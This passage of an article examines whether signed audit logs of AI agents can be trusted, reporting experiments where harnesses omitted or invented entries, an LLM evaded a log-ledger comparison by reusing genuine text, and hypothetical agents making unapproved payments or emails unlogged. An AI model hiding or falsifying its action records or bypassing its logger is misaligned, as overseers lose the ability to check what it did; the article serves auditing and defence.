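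The researchers also found missing entries that nobody had deliberately removed. SWE-agent, the bug-fixing program, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent. SWE-agent had refused most of the missing calls, so the records mainly omit things the model tried to do, not actions it carried out. A signature on one of these records would still verify, and an auditor would see no sign that anything was missing.

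The researchers judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Of those 33, 31 came from SWE-agent, so the rate depends heavily on a fault in that one program and is weak evidence about agent logs in general.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a false audit record can be spotted by reading it closely. They copied 115 genuine records and, in each copy, either removed one entry, rewrote one or added one for an event that never happened. Three language models judged every original and every copy, without seeing the two side by side. Twenty human volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

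| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Random guessing would give a difference of zero. Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it readily labeled records as altered. All four readers did better than chance, but none did well enough to settle a dispute.

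The rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to spot. The researchers revised their method until a strong model, shown both versions together, could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

The readers did much better at explaining what had gone wrong in a run. Given the record, the test output and the final code, the three models named the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. But they overestimated how well the material supported their answers. Each model quoted passages as evidence and stated which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The share they claimed was too high by 18 percentage points for Claude, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. An AI reviewer's confident account of a run is therefore weak evidence that the record is sound.

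Claude and DeepSeek also read the records from the test with aider, and the researchers asked them directly whether each was a faithful account of the run:

| Record | Claude called unfaithful | DeepSeek called unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False sentence added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could distinguish an omission from an honest record. Claude detected the false sentence every time, probably because the record contained no test output to support it. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 false additions but also 11 of the 14 honest records, so its result doesn't show that it could distinguish them.

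### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then compared each record with a ledger that the harness could not write to. The harness has to call the model, so a separate program logged every request and reply. The harness also has to act on the computer, so another part of the ledger logged every process that started and every file that changed. The comparison has two parts:

1. Look in the harness's record for each entry in the ledger. One that is missing is an omission.
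2. Look in the ledger for each entry in the harness's record. One that is missing is an invention or a rewrite.

The second part needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the model. For example, the run ends before the harness sends the last tool's output back to the model.

| Test | Falsehoods reported | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
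| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers set aside the held-out records when writing their rules, but added some exemptions after reading them. The false-alarm figure for those records therefore makes the comparison look more accurate than it is. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records.

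The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test, because the researchers fixed every rule before those records existed. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 genuine records, and these reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped those tool calls. Even with no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence and assuming the runs are independent. At that rate, an auditor checking 10,000 records could face a few hundred false alarms.

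The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to get one false entry past the comparison in each of 100 records. It failed all 65 times that it wrote new text but succeeded all 35 times that it repeated a genuine sentence, because the original rule required only that the ledger contain the text. A stricter rule, which let each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second of two rounds. However, it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness, which the original rule had not flagged.

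A harness that gives false results to the model as well as to the auditor is harder to catch, because the logged model traffic then contains them too. The researchers built one that changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The traffic showed a pass, but the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code, which indicated failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

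All of these results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, run on five harnesses by one operator. The ledger cannot check the content of a run's final tool output, and the comparison ignores the prompts a harness writes, so a false entry in either place would pass. For a7, such a ledger could show that the payment program started and what the harness sent the model about it, but not whether money left the account.

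### Two histories with the same signed log

Dai and colleagues show that one kind of seal missed omissions in one experiment. Zhao gives a proof that covers every kind of seal. The proof, applied to a7's four payments of 1 December, compares two possible mornings:

1. On the first, a7 makes four payments, a manager approves each one, and the harness logs and signs all four.
2. On the second, a7 makes the same four approved payments. At 09:20 it also makes a fifth, of 5,000, which nobody approved and the harness does not log.
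3. The four signed records are identical on both mornings. So are the hash links between them and any checkpoint of them that a witness holds.
4. Any procedure that reads only this material gets the same input in both cases, so it has to return the same verdict.
5. The claim "a manager approved every payment" is true of the first morning and false of the second. "Supported" would be wrong for the second, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first.

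A procedure that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable". The argument holds for any amount of computing power, so a longer key or a stronger hash function doesn't change the result. Numbering the records doesn't help either, because the harness numbers only the records it writes, so both logs run from 1 to 4 without a gap.

The proof concerns certainty, so an auditor can still think the first morning more likely, for example because the operator's earlier logs always matched its bank statements. Zhao sets aside sampling and materiality, which let professional auditors reach a conclusion without checking every item. The proof also applies only if an unapproved payment could leave no trace in any independent record the auditor reads. Bank statements covering every account a7 can use would rule that out, because they would show the fifth payment.

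Disproving a claim can take much less evidence than proving it. If independent records show a payment by a7, and a complete list of approvals has none for that payment, then the claim that every payment by a7 was approved is false, however many other records are missing.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao works through an example with invented records. A firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. That statement is too vague to check, so Zhao rewrites it to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm. The grant is a permission issued by a separate authorization server, and it must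 name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash.

The agent's log for March 2026 contains three such emails, and its signatures and hash chain verify. But the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth.

It is tempting to conclude that the agent broke the policy and hid it. But the records fit several explanations:

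| What happened | Did the agent break the policy? |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by a route that bypassed its logger | Yes |
| The agent sent it as usual and the log lost the entry | Yes |
| An employee sent it from the same account | No, because the policy covers only the agent |

The signed log is identical in all three cases. Zhao's verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable" until another record, such as a gateway entry that identifies the sending program, shows who sent it. If that entry identified the agent as the sender, and the server's list of grants was complete, this email alone would disprove the firm's claim.

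For another email in the example, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm the message in a chat window, but the server never issued a grant. The signed entry shows only that the software logged a click under that user's account. It does not show that the user had seen the recipient and the attachment, which the policy was meant to ensure.

These verdicts depend on assumptions that a real firm might not meet. Zhao assumes that every external email passes through the gateway, but an agent that can browse the web might send a file through a webmail site. Zhao also treats the gateway as independent because another team runs it. That may satisfy an internal auditor who distrusts the agent's team, but a customer in a dispute with the firm would still have to rely on the firm's own records.

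Zhao also assumes that the agent and its operators may omit entries but never invent them. Aider's 14 false sentences show that software can do both. Allowing invented entries does not weaken the proof about the two mornings, because it only adds histories that fit the same log. But it weakens the verdict on the email with the click, which relies on the agent's own entry to identify the agent as the sender. Someone might then have invented that entry to blame the agent for an employee's email.

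### What each remedy adds

The proposed remedies give the auditor evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the harness. Each one depends on someone else instead.

| Remedy | What it adds | Whom the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A signer that the agent cannot reach | The agent cannot rewrite its own history | Whoever tells the signer what to sign |
| A gateway's or recipient's own record | Evidence of what happened and of missing entries | The gateway or recipient, and whoever closed off other routes |
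| Hardware attestation | Evidence of which software ran | The chip maker and the authors of that software |

Moving the signing key away from the agent addresses the practical problem of log tampering. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of Asqav, recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the receipts out of its reach, which prevents an agent that misbehaves from later removing the evidence.

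A separate signer that accepts any text from the harness will sign a false amount. A hardware vault has the same limit, because it stops people from copying the key but not from submitting false text to be signed. The signer is more useful if it sits between the agent and the payment service and signs the requests that pass through it. Its signed record then matches what the agent requested, but still doesn't show whether the bank paid.

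The bank's record shows that a7 paid 900, even if the harness logged a different amount, and it also shows payments that the harness left out. To compare the two records, an auditor needs the amount and recipient of each payment, plus a reference number that appears in both. Without these, two payments made a minute apart can be hard to match. In a stricter design, the bank would refuse any request that came without a signed log entry. This would prevent unlogged payments through that bank, though a7 might still have access to another one.

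A company that supplies an AI model can also be a second source. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator that rewrote its own ledger could not have changed those copies. For the two harnesses tested later, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Model traffic is only a partial substitute for a bank statement, because it shows only what a7 requested and what the harness reported back.

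Hardware attestation lets a verifier check the software that writes the log. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The verifier can compare the hash with that of an approved version. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that uses attestation for AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells secure computing technology, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would oversee the specification. A TRACE record links an agent's tools, policies and data classifications to the software that ran and the environment it ran in. TRACE uses an AMD feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company's staff can't read it.

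OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that TRACE lets people prove what agents "actually did". Attestation cannot prove that much. If SWE-agent ran under it, the record could prove that the program was the unmodified SWE-agent, but the unmodified SWE-agent drops tool calls from its log. Attestation also provides no evidence of what the bank did. It mainly makes it harder for an operator to swap in a dishonest harness. If independent experts had examined a harness and confirmed that it logs each payment request before sending it, attestation would let an auditor rely on their findings for a particular run. *Infosecurity Magazine* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks, but downloads do not show how many organisations use it or whether anyone has tested its claims.

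An operator that attests its harness and also gives customers access to the bank's records leaves far fewer ways to deceive them than one that only attests its harness. But the extra records can expose private information to more people, so Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict and that its keeper limit access to it.

### Why an honest operator would still seal its log

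Defenders of sealed logs can accept all of this and still fairly reply that, to deceive an auditor, an operator must plan the false entry before knowing which payments will matter. Dai and colleagues, for example, had to modify aider before the runs started. At 09:00 on 1 December, nobody knows that a customer will dispute a7's payment in March, so the operator has no reason to falsify the entry, and the harness records 100 and signs it. When the dispute begins, the operator may wish the record were different, but can't change it unnoticed once a customer or witness holds a copy or a checkpoint.

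A signed copy held by someone else also commits the operator to one version of events, which others can compare with their own records. If the bank's record shows 900 and the log shows 100, the operator has to explain the difference. In Zhao's example, a firm that had already given an outsider a checkpoint of its three-entry log could not quietly add the fourth email after seeing the gateway's records.

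I don't think this reply answers Zhao's proof, since Zhao accepts that signatures protect the entries a log contains. The disagreement is mostly about what people advertise. A seal strongly protects records that were accurate when they were made, but it gives no protection against a harness that omits or misreports events from the start, whether by design or through a fault like SWE-agent's. Dai and colleagues sealed their outside ledger with a hash chain and public timestamps, because a second record is also worth little if someone can rewrite it later.

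### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logs but not seals. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to Help Net Security, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. Companies must usually keep them for at least six months. Article 12 does not prescribe a format or mention tamper-proofing.

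An unsealed log that agrees with a bank's records is still useful evidence. The developer of Asqav therefore overstates a reasonable point when he argues in the same article that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it silently and cannot show otherwise. A system with an outside signing key and a chain of receipts could also leave out the events that Article 12 is meant to capture. He writes that any such system will satisfy the intent of Article 12, but Article 12's wording does not establish this.

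These duties apply later than many companies had planned for. The EU changed the law in July 2026, so the deadline of 2 August 2026 in the Help Net Security article is out of date. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether these rules cover an agent depends on its use, so one that only pays routine invoices may not be covered.

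A September 2026 draft from an IETF working group, AIMS (AI Identity Management System), goes further on seals and states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This binds only those who choose to implement the draft, which is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log with a valid seal could therefore meet the minimum by recording that a7 asked to make a payment, without recording the amount. Zhao wants future guidance to require those details and to name a second party that records each important kind of action.

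Two standards that cover AI logging were close to completion in September 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final ballot stage since 28 August, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao could not obtain either text, and so does not say whether they will require tamper evidence or an independent second record.
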